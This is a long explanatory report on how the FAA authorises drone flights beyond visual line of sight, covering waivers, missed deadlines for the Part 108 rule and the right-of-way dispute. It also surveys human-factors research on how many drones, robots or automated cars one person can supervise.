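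FedEx removed visual observers in clearer stages at Memphis International Airport. In March 2022, it received a waiver to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, with observers, at a site away from the airport. It began flying with observers on airport property that October. In April 2023, it applied to fly without them, and it first did so that August. In October 2023, a new waiver also let it fly over people and moving vehicles.

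This sequence resembles the stepwise expansion that Bishop and colleagues suggest, but FedEx had to apply for each step. The FAA's account includes no number of flights or failure rate that would have qualified FedEx. The months with observers probably helped FedEx write a better application, but they did not trigger the observers' withdrawal.

### From single cases to standard types

In 2023, the FAA considered requests from four companies, including the delivery firms Zipline and UPS Flight Forward, for wider flights beyond visual line of sight. The companies sought exemptions, which cover operations that a Part 107 waiver cannot. FLYING's *FAA Eyes Beyond Visual Line of Sight Approvals for 4 More Firms* reported that the agency asked for public comments for 20 days and planned to use data from such flights to help write a general rule. An FAA official named Morris told DroneLife (2023)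 that the exemptions were "paving the way for others". A later applicant with no flight record of its own could point to a design that the FAA had already accepted.

The same article describes a case in which the good record of many earlier operators did make permission easier for later ones to get. The FAA had handled requests to spray crops by drone through its traditional process for aircraft, which took nine months to a year. After approving hundreds of requests and seeing few incidents, it adopted a quicker, risk-based process.

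Shielded flights became a standard type in much the same way. Percepto, which sells inspection drones, obtained a nationwide waiver. According to Innovate Energy Now's *Percepto Receives BVLOS Waiver for Drone Operations in Shielded Airspace Nationwide*, it could fly within 200 feet of assets at critical infrastructure sites, with nobody on site and no detection system. Skydio's *We’ve helped our customers secure 160+ FAA waivers* lists police departments and sheriff's offices under two recurring labels, "200' + ADS-B" and "200' Shielded", both without observers. Public agencies often fly under a different part of the regulations from companies, but for both, the FAA no longer has to consider each operation from scratch if the applicant accepts a familiar height limit and substitute for the observer.

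Standard types also allowed a faster process. Skydio says a waiver can now cover remote flights with nobody on site, which previously needed a slower and more expensive exemption. According to its 2026 strategy report, the FAA has started using AI to process Part 107 waivers so that it can handle more with less labour.

A waiver's conditions mostly govern how the operator conducts its flights. For example, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver 107W-2025-01403* makes a named person responsible to the agency for safety. That person must ensure that the pilot and any observers know the waiver's terms and are familiar with Part 107, and must be able to produce evidence of this. These duties do not set a failure rate at which the FAA would withdraw its permission.

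### What the auditors counted in 2025

On 30 June 2025, the Inspector General published an audit of the FAA's work on drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the FAA had issued 190 BVLOS waivers to 134 operators by October 2024. By the time of the audit, participants in the FAA's BEYOND programme had made more than 44,000 BVLOS flights, but fewer than 763 of them, about 2 percent, were without a visual observer. Operators in two other FAA partnership programmes had made about 80,000 BVLOS flights, and the auditors found none without observers.

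By 2024, several participants had permission to fly without observers, but the FAA recorded only 2 percent of the programme's flights as doing so. Waivers are therefore a poor guide to actual practice. The exact share is uncertain because the FAA's records contained errors. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* describes one operator whose BVLOS flights the FAA recorded as having an observer, although the operator told auditors that it had used none. If this error was common, the true share was higher than 2 percent. Auditors also found operators listed under the wrong programme.

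The audit also reports 1,229 "approvals for BVLOS operations" in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023. Commercial UAV News (2025) interpreted these as waivers, but that cannot be right if the FAA had issued only 190 BVLOS waivers by October 2024. Exemptions and air carrier certificates would not account for the difference, since the FAA had certified only six drone companies as air carriers for package delivery.

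The larger figure most probably counts individual operations covered by the FAA's permissions. Unmanned Airspace reports it alongside a forecast of more than one million by 2027. A million permits would be far too many, because the FAA expects the whole US commercial fleet to number only 1.18 million drones in 2029, but a million flights a year would be plausible. The partnership programmes had already logged roughly 125,000 BVLOS flights in total, so tens of thousands in a year is also plausible. However, neither trade account defines the unit, so the figure should not be used to measure how many operators have permission.

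The counts of waivers are hard to reconcile. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, the industry association AUVSI counts 203 BVLOS waivers approved in 2024 alone, more than the audit's total for all years up to October. Some of the 203 may have been approved in the last months of 2024, or the auditors may have counted only certain kinds. GAO found that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 by December 2025. However waivers are counted, approvals clearly became much more common after the period the auditors studied, so their 2 percent figure describes an early stage.

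### The target of eight flights

Participants met or exceeded only one of BEYOND's six operational targets. Under the target for flying without observers, each lead participant was supposed to complete eight BVLOS operational flights without an observer in one month, and then fly more in the following months. Three of the eight participants partly met this target. Only one participant achieved what the auditors considered scalable operations without observers.

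The target measured whether an operator could make such flights a routine part of its work. Test flights did not count, and the requirement for growth was meant to distinguish a real service from a demonstration. This matched the programme's aim of repeatable and scalable operations, but meeting the target provided almost no evidence of safety. By the calculation behind the rule of three, eight flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 percent. Even if all of the roughly 760 flights without observers had used identical equipment and gone perfectly, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 250 flights.

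The target also came after permission. FedEx obtained its first authorisation to fly without observers at the Memphis airport in August 2023 and completed its eight flights in February 2024. The target only measured progress. Although it resembles an exposure trigger, reaching it did not allow an operator to do anything further.

Participants had two main objections. Four of the eight told the auditors that the targets did not suit their proposed operations. A monthly quota, for instance, suits a delivery company better than a fire department that flies when somebody goes missing. All eight also blamed technical problems and the lack of a shared traffic management system, known as UTM. Drone operators use UTM to exchange flight plans through specialist service companies, so that several can use the same airspace without observers. The FAA first authorised this for commercial operators in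 North Texas in July 2024, near the end of BEYOND's first phase.

The flight counts support the first objection. Two participants flew 95 percent of all BVLOS flights in BEYOND, leaving about 2,200 for the other six, or roughly eight a month each over the programme's four years, with or without observers. To meet the target, a typical small participant would have had to make nearly all its BVLOS flights in an average month without observers. A delivery firm, for example, could have met it with a tiny fraction of its flights.

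All but one of the participants had to deal with a change of FAA programme manager, which made things worse. The FAA also stopped collecting data on economic and social benefits, although economic viability was one of the programme's aims and the main reason to remove observers. The Inspector General made seven recommendations, including new targets and a way to add participants, and the FAA agreed to all of them. In August 2026, the FAA announced that it would add up to eight lead participants to BEYOND's second phase, and Daleo, a reporter for FLYING, wrote that the performance metrics would change too.

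### Complaints of delay and the FAA's reply

The drone industry welcomed the growing number of waivers but objected to depending on them. AUVSI estimated that the FAA approved 9 percent of Part 107 waiver applications in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024. It called waivers a bottleneck that was never meant to last. Its president told Congress in 2025 that individual waivers could not replace a comprehensive rule, according to Unmanned Airspace's *AUVSI president testifies*. A company that wants to fly in many places needs to know in advance what the FAA will accept, and an approval written for another operator only partly shows that.

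The FAA attributes many refusals to poor applications. Its *Waiver Trend Analysis* says that many are two sentences or less and do not contain enough information to assess the risk. However, GAO found in January 2023 that the FAA had not clearly explained how applicants for advanced operations could meet its requirements, or how it reviewed their requests. Some of the weak applications may therefore have come from operators who did not know what the agency wanted. The FAA accepted GAO's recommendation to look for clearer ways to explain both.

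The agency also defends its gradual approach. Its 2026 strategy report describes a "crawl-walk-run" method, in which small early operations produced data without disrupting other air traffic. FAA officials told Congress that they would continue to grant relief for complex flights but regarded a general BVLOS rule as a top priority. Some of the agency's processes did become faster. Drone companies' wait for an air carrier certificate fell from an average of two and a half years to six to eight months by the time of the 2025 audit. But DroneXL (2026) pointed out that the rule the BEYOND programme was supposed to inform was still unfinished in August 2026, after nearly six years and more than 70,000 flights.

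### How far waivers depended on performance

Waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) were mainly performance-based, but the FAA relied on a reviewed safety argument rather than measured results. It examined a design and a plan, asked how the drone would avoid other aircraft, and decided before the flights took place. Reaching a certain date or mileage was not enough alone to gain approval.

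The standard these arguments had to meet was often vague, though. "Can be safely conducted" leaves the reviewer to decide how much risk is acceptable. The later standard types are clearer, but a condition such as "below 200 feet with an ADS-B receiver" specifies only equipment and a place to fly. A full performance standard would also specify, for example, what share of approaching aircraft the system must detect and at what distance. The FAA came closer to this in September 2023, when it granted an exemption to uAvionix, a company using North Dakota's statewide network of radar and radio receivers. The agency found that the network met the applicable industry consensus standards, or alternative requirements that would keep the flights safe.

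It makes sense to judge detection equipment in advance, because flights test it only when another aircraft comes near, which may happen very rarely. Collisions are rarer still. Officials at the US National Transportation Safety Board told GAO that five of 37 domestic drone investigations since 2006 concerned a mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft. An operator could fly for years without observers and have no collision, even if its sensors didn't work. Engineers can learn more from a few days of staged encounters, in which a crewed aircraft approaches the drone from different directions.

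Operating data should then show whether the approved design works as well as the applicant promised, but the waiver system was weakest at collecting this data. According to FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, which justifies the agency's reporting requirements, FAA collects flight data from holders of exemptions and certain other approvals, and from holders of waivers that it considers medium or high risk. It expects only about 15 operators to file monthly flight reports, so most holders of BVLOS waivers contribute no data. Those who do report give monthly totals for each approval or drone, and file a separate report when something abnormal happens.

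The FAA says it has used these reports to calculate how often flights go wrong and to compare ways to reduce risk. The US Department of Transportation said in August 2026 that BEYOND had produced critical data that informed the coming BVLOS rule. The year before, the auditors had found that the data were of limited use for rulemaking. FAA offices kept the data in separate places, and manual entry left room for errors. Both accounts could be accurate if the operators' experience shaped the rule's general approach but the figures were too thin or unreliable to set its numerical limits.

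The FAA could have used the many flights with observers to estimate how the equipment would perform alone. Operators would have needed to record whether the equipment or the observer noticed each approaching aircraft first, and which aircraft the equipment missed. A monthly total of safe flights cannot provide that estimate.

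## What have fixed dates achieved in drone regulation?

Since 2012, Congress and the White House have repeatedly set dates by which the FAA should open the airspace to more drone flights. These dates bind the agency, but none of them allows operators to stop using visual observers when it arrives, so they are deadlines rather than calendar triggers. The FAA has missed every major deadline so far, and operators have continued to apply for waivers.

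### Five deadlines

Congress first charged the FAA with integrating drones into the national airspace in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. That year's law, the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, required a plan that set 30 September 2015 as the deadline for safely integrating civil drones. When that date passed, commercial operators still needed individual exemptions, and the general rule that followed in June 2016 required drones to stay within sight. The FAA says it is still working towards full integration.

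The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 was more specific. According to GAO, it gave the FAA four months to propose a BVLOS rule and 16 months from the proposal's publication to issue the final rule. The proposal was due on 16 September 2024. The FAA published it, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late. Because the 16 months ran from publication, the delay moved the deadline for the final rule from January 2026 to 7 December 2026.

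President Trump added two more dates with the White House's *Executive Order 14307* (2025), signed on 6 June. It called for a proposed rule within 30 days and a final rule within 240 days "of the date of this order, as appropriate". Such a deadline is easy to check only if everyone agrees on when the count began, and sources gave different dates for the final rule. Counting from 6 June gives 1 February 2026, the date that DroneXL also uses. Morgan Lewis (2025) put the deadline at 3 December 2025, which is 180 days after the order. DLA Piper (2025) expected March or April 2026, which fits a count from the proposal's publication.

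The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). OIRA reviews major rules before agencies publish them. It still had the rule on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

| Origin of the date | Task | Deadline | Outcome |
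|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 law | Safe integration of civil drones | 30 September 2015 | Still incomplete |
| 2024 law | Proposed BVLOS rule | 16 September 2024 | Published 7 August 2025 |
| 2025 executive order | Proposed BVLOS rule | 6 July 2025 | Published 7 August 2025 |
| 2025 executive order | Final BVLOS rule | 1 February 2026 | Missed |
| 2024 law | Final BVLOS rule | 7 December 2026 | In White House review on 3 December |

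### What Part 108 would change

The final text was not yet public when OIRA received it, so the 2025 proposal is the only guide to what the new system might look like. Under Part 107, a company needs a waiver to fly drones out of sight. Part 108 would generally allow such flights at or below 400 feet for operators with one of two kinds of authorisation. DroneLife points out that the company itself would hold the authorisation. Part 107 places responsibility on an individual, which made company-wide waivers awkward.

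The lighter authorisation, a permit, would cover lower-risk operations, and the FAA could issue it promptly, according to the agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. In return, operators would accept limits on fleet size, which the law firm Pillsbury lists as 100 drones for package delivery and 25 each for agriculture, surveying and "civic interest" (government-related) work. A delivery drone could weigh up to 55 pounds and fly over areas as densely populated as suburbs, Supply Chain Dive reports.

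Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate. The FAA would review these proposed operations thoroughly and watch the operator more closely afterwards. The operator would also have to run a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and controlling hazards.

The fleet limits cap how much use the lighter review can cover and do not loosen as flights accumulate, so they are not exposure triggers. A delivery company with 100 drones would need a certificate to add another, no matter how well the first 100 had flown.

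Before flying, every operator would need the FAA's approval for its area as well as a permit or certificate. The operator would have to give the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights and a procedure for lost communications. This step would still resemble a waiver, since someone at the FAA would have to examine each area. But the reviewer would no longer need to judge the aircraft from scratch, because manufacturers would already have tested it against standards agreed by industry and accepted by the FAA.

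The proposal would also change who supervises the drones. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate. The proposal uses a general standard instead of a fixed ratio to limit how many drones one coordinator may oversee. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, summarises the standard as no more aircraft than the coordinator can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would evaluate plans to fly several drones at once case by case. This approach could let coordinators oversee more drones as automation improves, but a reviewer would need evidence of how many drones a person can handle when something goes wrong.

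| Element of the proposal | What the FAA would look at | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Fleet size, weight and population below | Limits on scale, not time or past results |
| Certificate | Safety management, training and the planned operation | Performance, through a reviewed safety argument |
| Aircraft | Tests against industry standards | Performance, through measured results |
| Operating area | Boundaries, number of flights, communications | Performance, through a reviewed plan |
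| Several drones at once | The operator's proposal | Performance, through case-by-case review |

None of these elements reduces supervision on a set date or after a set number of flight hours. The FAA's description of the proposal as performance-based is therefore broadly fair, although operators must argue for most of the performance in advance, as they did under the agency's approach to waivers.

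Part 108 could greatly improve the evidence collected after it takes effect. Few waiver holders send the FAA flight data. Under the proposal, operators would report each drone's total flight hours, along with unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and any flight that damaged more than $500 of property. The FAA could then calculate failure rates per flight hour across the industry. However, the fact sheet's list does not include close encounters with crewed aircraft, which would best show whether a drone can do without an observer.

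### Who gives way

The most disputed part of the proposal concerns which aircraft must give way when a drone meets a crewed aircraft. Today a small drone must give way to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, it would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, either by ADS-B or by a simpler device that the FAA plans to define. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to the drone. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

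Suppose a delivery drone crosses the path of a crop duster that has no ADS-B transmitter. The pilot would have to avoid the drone, but may be unable to see something so small from a fast, low-flying aircraft. The drone would not normally transmit ADS-B either. It would broadcast a signal called Remote ID, but FAA officials told GAO that they did not design this to help pilots detect drones, and one study found that its range varied greatly between devices. According to the FAA's summary, the drone must detect and avoid "other cooperating aircraft", which excludes aircraft that don't broadcast. The pilot and the drone might therefore not detect each other in time.

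The agricultural pilots' trade association, NAAA, objected at once, writing in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Harrison, who works for the helicopter industry's association, asks whether the final rule will keep everyone already flying at low altitude as safe as before. AirData, a drone software company, counts nearly 3,100 public comments on the proposal, more than half of them about right of way.

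The argument for the change is that drones cannot easily give way to aircraft that do not broadcast their position, because such aircraft are hard to detect by other means. Cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, microphones pick up wind and road traffic, and ground radar covers only a fixed area. An advisory committee of industry and public representatives therefore recommended in 2022 that aircraft without transmitters yield to drones. This would give pilots a reason to carry transmitters, which make aircraft easier for everyone to avoid.

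FAA officials told GAO that the committee's version did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military aircraft allowed to switch theirs off. The agency's solution for aircraft without ADS-B is a cheap portable transmitter that works in any aircraft, even one without an electrical system. Most of the organisations that GAO interviewed supported the idea.

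The change's safety may depend mainly on that device, which is not ready. The FAA tested prototypes in 2024 and found that the signal weakened depending on where the pilot mounted the device, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and that these losses could compound. Portable units also lack approval for general use on all types of aircraft. An earlier FAA standard for a simple beacon never led to a product, partly because of development costs, and some pilots do not want others to track them. The FAA could have the new right-of-way rule take effect only after a device passes realistic tests, since otherwise pilots would have to yield without a dependable way to avoid that duty.

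The FAA reopened public comments from 28 January to 11 February 2026 to ask seven questions about broadcasting and detection, according to Adams and Reese's *Part 108 Update* (2026). The executive order had called for a finished rule by 1 February, but on that date the agency was still collecting views on the rule's most contested provision.

### Plans without milestones

That same month, GAO published its review of how drones detect and avoid other aircraft. The review covered the FAA's long-term aim beyond Part 108, which is an airspace where every aircraft shares its position electronically. FAA officials said this would require new technology, because drones can receive ADS-B signals but are generally not allowed to send them. The US Department of Transportation told GAO that ADS-B alone was not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

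The FAA expects the first parts of this system to work by about 2035, according to its planning documents. One of its roadmaps shows work on detection and avoidance running from 2024 to 2030, but it lists only four milestones, all in 2025 and 2026, and does not explain how the agency would reach its goal for all drones. GAO found that the FAA had not established who was responsible for what, or which technical results it needed and by when. GAO recommended that the FAA define clear roles, estimate costs and set technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

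A date such as 2030 is of limited use without milestones, because nobody can tell in 2028 whether the work is on schedule. A technical milestone sets a date for a specific result, such as a transmitter that other aircraft can reliably detect at a stated range. If that result is late, planners have an early reason to delay whatever depends on it. Congress has required the FAA to produce a plan for the future airspace by May 2027, including the roles, costs and technical milestones for carrying it out.

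FAA officials told GAO that the gap arose because they had put their limited resources into the BVLOS rule and into approving waivers. The rule had legal deadlines, and applicants were waiting for the waivers. Both will eventually depend on technical work that had no legal deadline and no waiting applicants, at least until 2027.

### Permissions that end

A fixed date can also end an approval automatically. American Robotics' approval of January 2021, for example, would have lapsed at the end of January 2023 if the company had done nothing, without the FAA having to prove that the flights had become unsafe.

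Part 107 has no lighter test for renewal. An operator that wants to continue needs another waiver, so it must again describe the operation and show that it can conduct it safely. The FAA could then compare the original plan with what happened, but it often lacks the flight data, so it may assess the written application more than the operator's actual flights. An expiry date guarantees a new decision, but the quality of that decision depends on the record the operator provides.

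Part 108 would use expiry for another purpose, to move operators from individual terms to common ones. Nilsson expects existing waivers and exemptions to remain valid during a transition period set by the FAA, after which their holders would have to meet the new rule. For package delivery, the FAA has made the move depend on events instead of a date. Drone deliveries will continue under the existing air carrier rules until the agency issues the final rule and "completes prerequisite tasks", according to its environmental review of such flights.

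Delays to the rule also create work, because the FAA will keep accepting applications for waivers and exemptions until the rule is final, including from operators whose permissions expire before then.

### Do deadlines speed things up?

The executive order can have sped up only the last stage of the FAA's proposal. The FAA published the proposal two months after the order, but it had been working on the rule since 2021 and had already missed the 2024 law's deadline. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that a draft reached OIRA in late 2024, went back to the FAA before President Biden left office, and returned to OIRA in May 2025, the month before the order. The 2024 law may have done more to speed up the proposal, since the first draft reached OIRA within a few months of the law's September deadline, though the FAA might have finished it then anyway.

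The final rule offers a slightly better test of fixed dates. The FAA took about 11 months to go from proposal to final draft, missing the White House's February deadline, set by executive order, by five months but finishing five months before the 2024 law's deadline. By 3 December, OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, had used nearly all of that remaining time. The deadlines applied to the FAA, but much of the later delay occurred in the White House.

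The agency also faced few consequences for missing these deadlines. By its own terms, the executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and the words "as appropriate" weaken its date further. The 2024 law set a firmer duty, but the FAA's first delay also postponed its second deadline. The delays hurt drone companies, which "feel the consequences of no action every day", as the director of one of their associations told FLYING. A deadline with an automatic consequence would be stronger. If Congress had made BVLOS flights legal on 7 December 2026 with or without a rule, the FAA would have had a strong reason to finish the rule by then, but the date would have become a calendar trigger.

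Critics reply that deadlines force decisions before the evidence is ready. The executive order is a good example. It gave the FAA 30 days both to propose the rule and to establish clear measures of the safety and performance of BVLOS flights, so nobody could have gathered results under those measures in time to shape the proposal. The FAA also proposed its right-of-way change before it had a portable transmitter ready for general use.

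Yet the FAA missed the February deadline rather than rush out a final rule. It asked more questions, and DroneXL attributes the delay to the right-of-way dispute, not to slow bureaucracy. The deadline was too weak to force a decision, so it neither caused a premature rule nor prevented delay. The extra time may not have produced much better evidence, because a 14-day comment period is long enough to gather opinions and existing data but too short to design and fly new trials of whether pilots and drones can avoid each other.

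Even publishing the rule on 7 December would not remove any observers that day. Companies would still need permits or certificates, approved areas and accepted aircraft, and the FAA would have to finish its prerequisite tasks. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* expect commercial growth to require more work after the rule is published.

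## How many machines can one person supervise?

The FAA's proposed drone rule sets no fixed limit on how many aircraft one flight coordinator may oversee. Researchers have tried for about two decades to work out how many machines a person can handle. They usually start with a formula that compares how long a machine can run alone with how long a person needs to help it. The formula tends to overestimate the number, mainly because people do not notice every problem right away.

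### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave the name "fan-out" to the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away from it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. The formula is

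fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for nine minutes before it needs help, and each problem takes one minute to solve. The fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine are running, and by the time she has helped those nine, the first needs her again.

Olsen and Goodrich wrote of interaction "effort" because much of the work is mental and hard to time. They also warned against pursuing a long neglect time for its own sake. A robot that drives at half speed takes twice as long to reach its next obstacle, so its neglect time doubles, but it also does half the work. Both quantities also depend on the number of robots. Each extra robot gives the operator more to remember, which makes every interaction harder.

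The formula also assumes that the operator never rests. In the example, each robot takes up 10 percent of her time, so ten robots take up all of it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, she could supervise seven robots instead of ten.

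For very capable machines, the fan-out formula gives team sizes that nobody has tried. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, reports that a robot working with test tubes needed 42 seconds of human help in 1,365 seconds of operation. Ten such robots would occupy a person for about 31 percent of the time, and the formula would allow 33. For a task with a disk, which needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472, it would allow 118. The researchers measured one robot at a time, and they warn that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

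### What waiting does to the answer

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the formula. A machine that needs help may have to queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong, which they call a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means seeing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Both kinds of waiting lengthen the time that each problem takes:

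fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example queues for one minute, the number one person can supervise falls from 10 to 9 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5.5. If each robot also stands unnoticed for two minutes before joining the queue, the number falls to 9 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.25, although the robots and the work are the same.

To measure how long drones wait for their supervisor, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 participants, nine of them with some piloting experience, to supervise four simulated military drones. The drones followed planned routes to their targets, and participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. On average, the drones waited 82 seconds while a participant worked on a problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds because the participant had not noticed that they needed anything. Including queues and unnoticed problems reduced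 the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent in the busier sessions.

How far the prediction fell depended on the software. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds, and the prediction still fell by 36 percent. Another version recommended schedule changes to prevent busy periods. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and problems piled up late in the session. More help from the computer can therefore leave a supervisor less aware of what the machines are doing.

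These percentages are uncertain. Only three people used each version, and a drone counted as unnoticed whenever it needed attention and the participant was not doing anything, even if they were thinking. The experiment always used four drones, so it shows what the formula predicts but does not test how many drones people can actually control. Waiting times also grow as the operator gets busier, so a company cannot assume that times measured with four machines will be the same with twelve.

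Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found another reason why the usual formulas overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. Neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long its supervisor believes it can. If the operator in the example checks each robot after four minutes, because she doesn't trust it for nine, she can handle only five robots. If she trusts each one for 14 minutes, it stands idle for five, and Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives 2.5. The paper therefore treats the robots' ability as setting an upper limit on how many a person can supervise, and the actual number falls further below that limit the more the person misjudges them.

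### Watching without intervening

Experimental estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise have ranged from two to twelve. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a study by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University, attributes much of this range to the design of the experiments. Most asked people to both watch the machines and fix their problems, so the estimates depended on how long the fixes took.

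Bogg and Birrell separated remote monitoring from remote operation. They asked 24 people to monitor simulated cars driving around suburbs modelled on Coventry, and to hand any car that seemed to need help to a separate remote operator. A companion paper, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), describes the set-up in more detail. Each participant watched three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute sessions. A large screen showed the view ahead of every car, the reason for any stop, and a timer that ran while the car stood still.

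Participants had the best situation awareness with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and often called for help that the car did not need. Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), adds that participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, and concludes that one person can safely monitor up to five cars.

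The two accounts differ on how well people supervised nine cars. The press release says that performance "dropped considerably", while the study's abstract says that people could handle temporary surges of up to nine without significant degradation. Both could be true if performance fell, but too unevenly across 24 people for the drop to be statistically significant. Bogg and Birrell had planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small to medium effect, so they could have missed a real drop of that size. The abstract is the better guide because it summarises the peer-reviewed paper. If it is right, people understood the scene best with five cars, and Bogg and Birrell did not find a hard limit.

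The number also doesn't transfer easily to a real control room. In the simulation, each car got into a situation that might require help about once every ten minutes, so participants faced a decision roughly every 67 seconds with nine cars and every 200 seconds with three. If cars needed help far less often, the same person might be able to watch more of them, or might become bored and miss things. The screen was also divided equally between the cars, so participants with more cars saw smaller pictures, which may account for part of the difference.

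### When the supervisor trusts the machine's own report

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* examines how the display affected these decisions. The border of a car's picture normally turned amber ten seconds after the car stopped, but for one event in each trial, Bogg and Birrell left it unchanged. They expected participants to miss more cars in need of help. Instead, participants intervened more often, both when the car needed help and when it was only waiting.

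The alert prevented unnecessary interventions, but it also prevented some that the researchers wanted. Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a compulsion to act that grows while a car stands still. In their account, the alert relieves the compulsion by suggesting that the car is aware of its situation. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. Over half of the unnecessary interventions involved cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers, when participants could not see what was happening inside. The alert's effect may also have a simpler explanation. Participants were told that amber meant the car expected its stop to be temporary, so those who left an amber car alone were following instructions.

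The car's messages had an even stronger influence. Participants helped 92 percent of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94 percent of the time when it did not. This is efficient if the car reliably detects when it needs help. But because participants rarely intervened without a request, they provided little protection against problems the car had missed, even though they were looking at the screen the whole time.

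### Helping several machines at once

In two other experiments, people also had to solve the problems. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson) describes a NASA simulation in which 12 drone pilots each supervised 12 food-delivery drones over San Diego. In each 15-minute trial, two temporary no-fly zones appeared, and the pilot had to send two or four drones around each. In half the trials, the software suggested new routes.

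The researchers tried to predict how hard the pilots would find the work from measurements such as the number of route changes and the time taken to send the first one. Their model correctly classified a pilot's rating as above or below the median in 64 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the kind of workload. Guessing would be right about half the time. The time to the first route change helped predict every kind of workload in the final models. Because this includes the time a pilot needs to turn to the problem and understand it, Chandarana and colleagues see the result as support for Cummings and Mitchell's view that reorienting is a large part of the job.

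The NASA experiment does not show that one person can supervise 12 drones. Every pilot had 12, so it cannot show whether 8 would have been safer or 20 just as good. Because of the pandemic, pilots had to give their commands by voice to a researcher who operated the controls, which split the work between two people. The analysis covers only ten of the pilots and leaves out the no-fly zones near high ground, where the suggested routes did not allow for the terrain and the pilot had to correct the altitude.

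In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants remotely assisted one to four automated cars at a time as the cars approached motorway roadworks. Participants had two minutes to guide all the cars through. They used three kinds of control: drawing a path with the mouse, placing separate points for the car to follow, or choosing between paths that the car suggested.

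Participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer as the number of requests rose, but the kind of control mattered about as much. Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. It was 6.1 when participants chose a suggested path and 9.7 when they drew one. With four requests, people who had to draw paths missed far more than people who could choose. A company could therefore assign more cars to each person by improving the software and the controls, without hiring more capable staff. But choosing a path only works if the car can suggest a good one, and in the study the researchers always provided one.

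Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be a suitable range. In their data, participants were more satisfied with one request than with two (lower scores on the scale are better), although the researchers report that satisfaction was highest with two. The range covers only cars that need help at the same time, so each person could supervise a much larger fleet.

The largest number comes from field trials by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *GURU* (2026) recounts that one person supervised a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The trials show that one person can be in charge of 100 robots, at least for a while, but not whether that person can still notice and correct the robots' mistakes.

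### Why measures of workload disagree

Most of these experiments used the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how much effort it took and how frustrated they felt. Researchers also record how quickly people respond and how many events they miss. These measures often point in different directions, as the results of Colley and colleagues show:

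| Simultaneous requests | Average NASA-TLX rating (out of 20) | Average deviation from the middle of the lane (summed over the route) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.5 | 100 |
| Two | 7.8 | 117 |
| Three | 8.9 | 134 |
| Four | 9.5 | 125 |

Participants found four requests slightly harder than three, but the cars' paths were, if anything, a little better. This may be because participants gave up on some cars and concentrated on the rest. If so, a company that looked only at how well its staff guided cars would overlook the cars they never reached.

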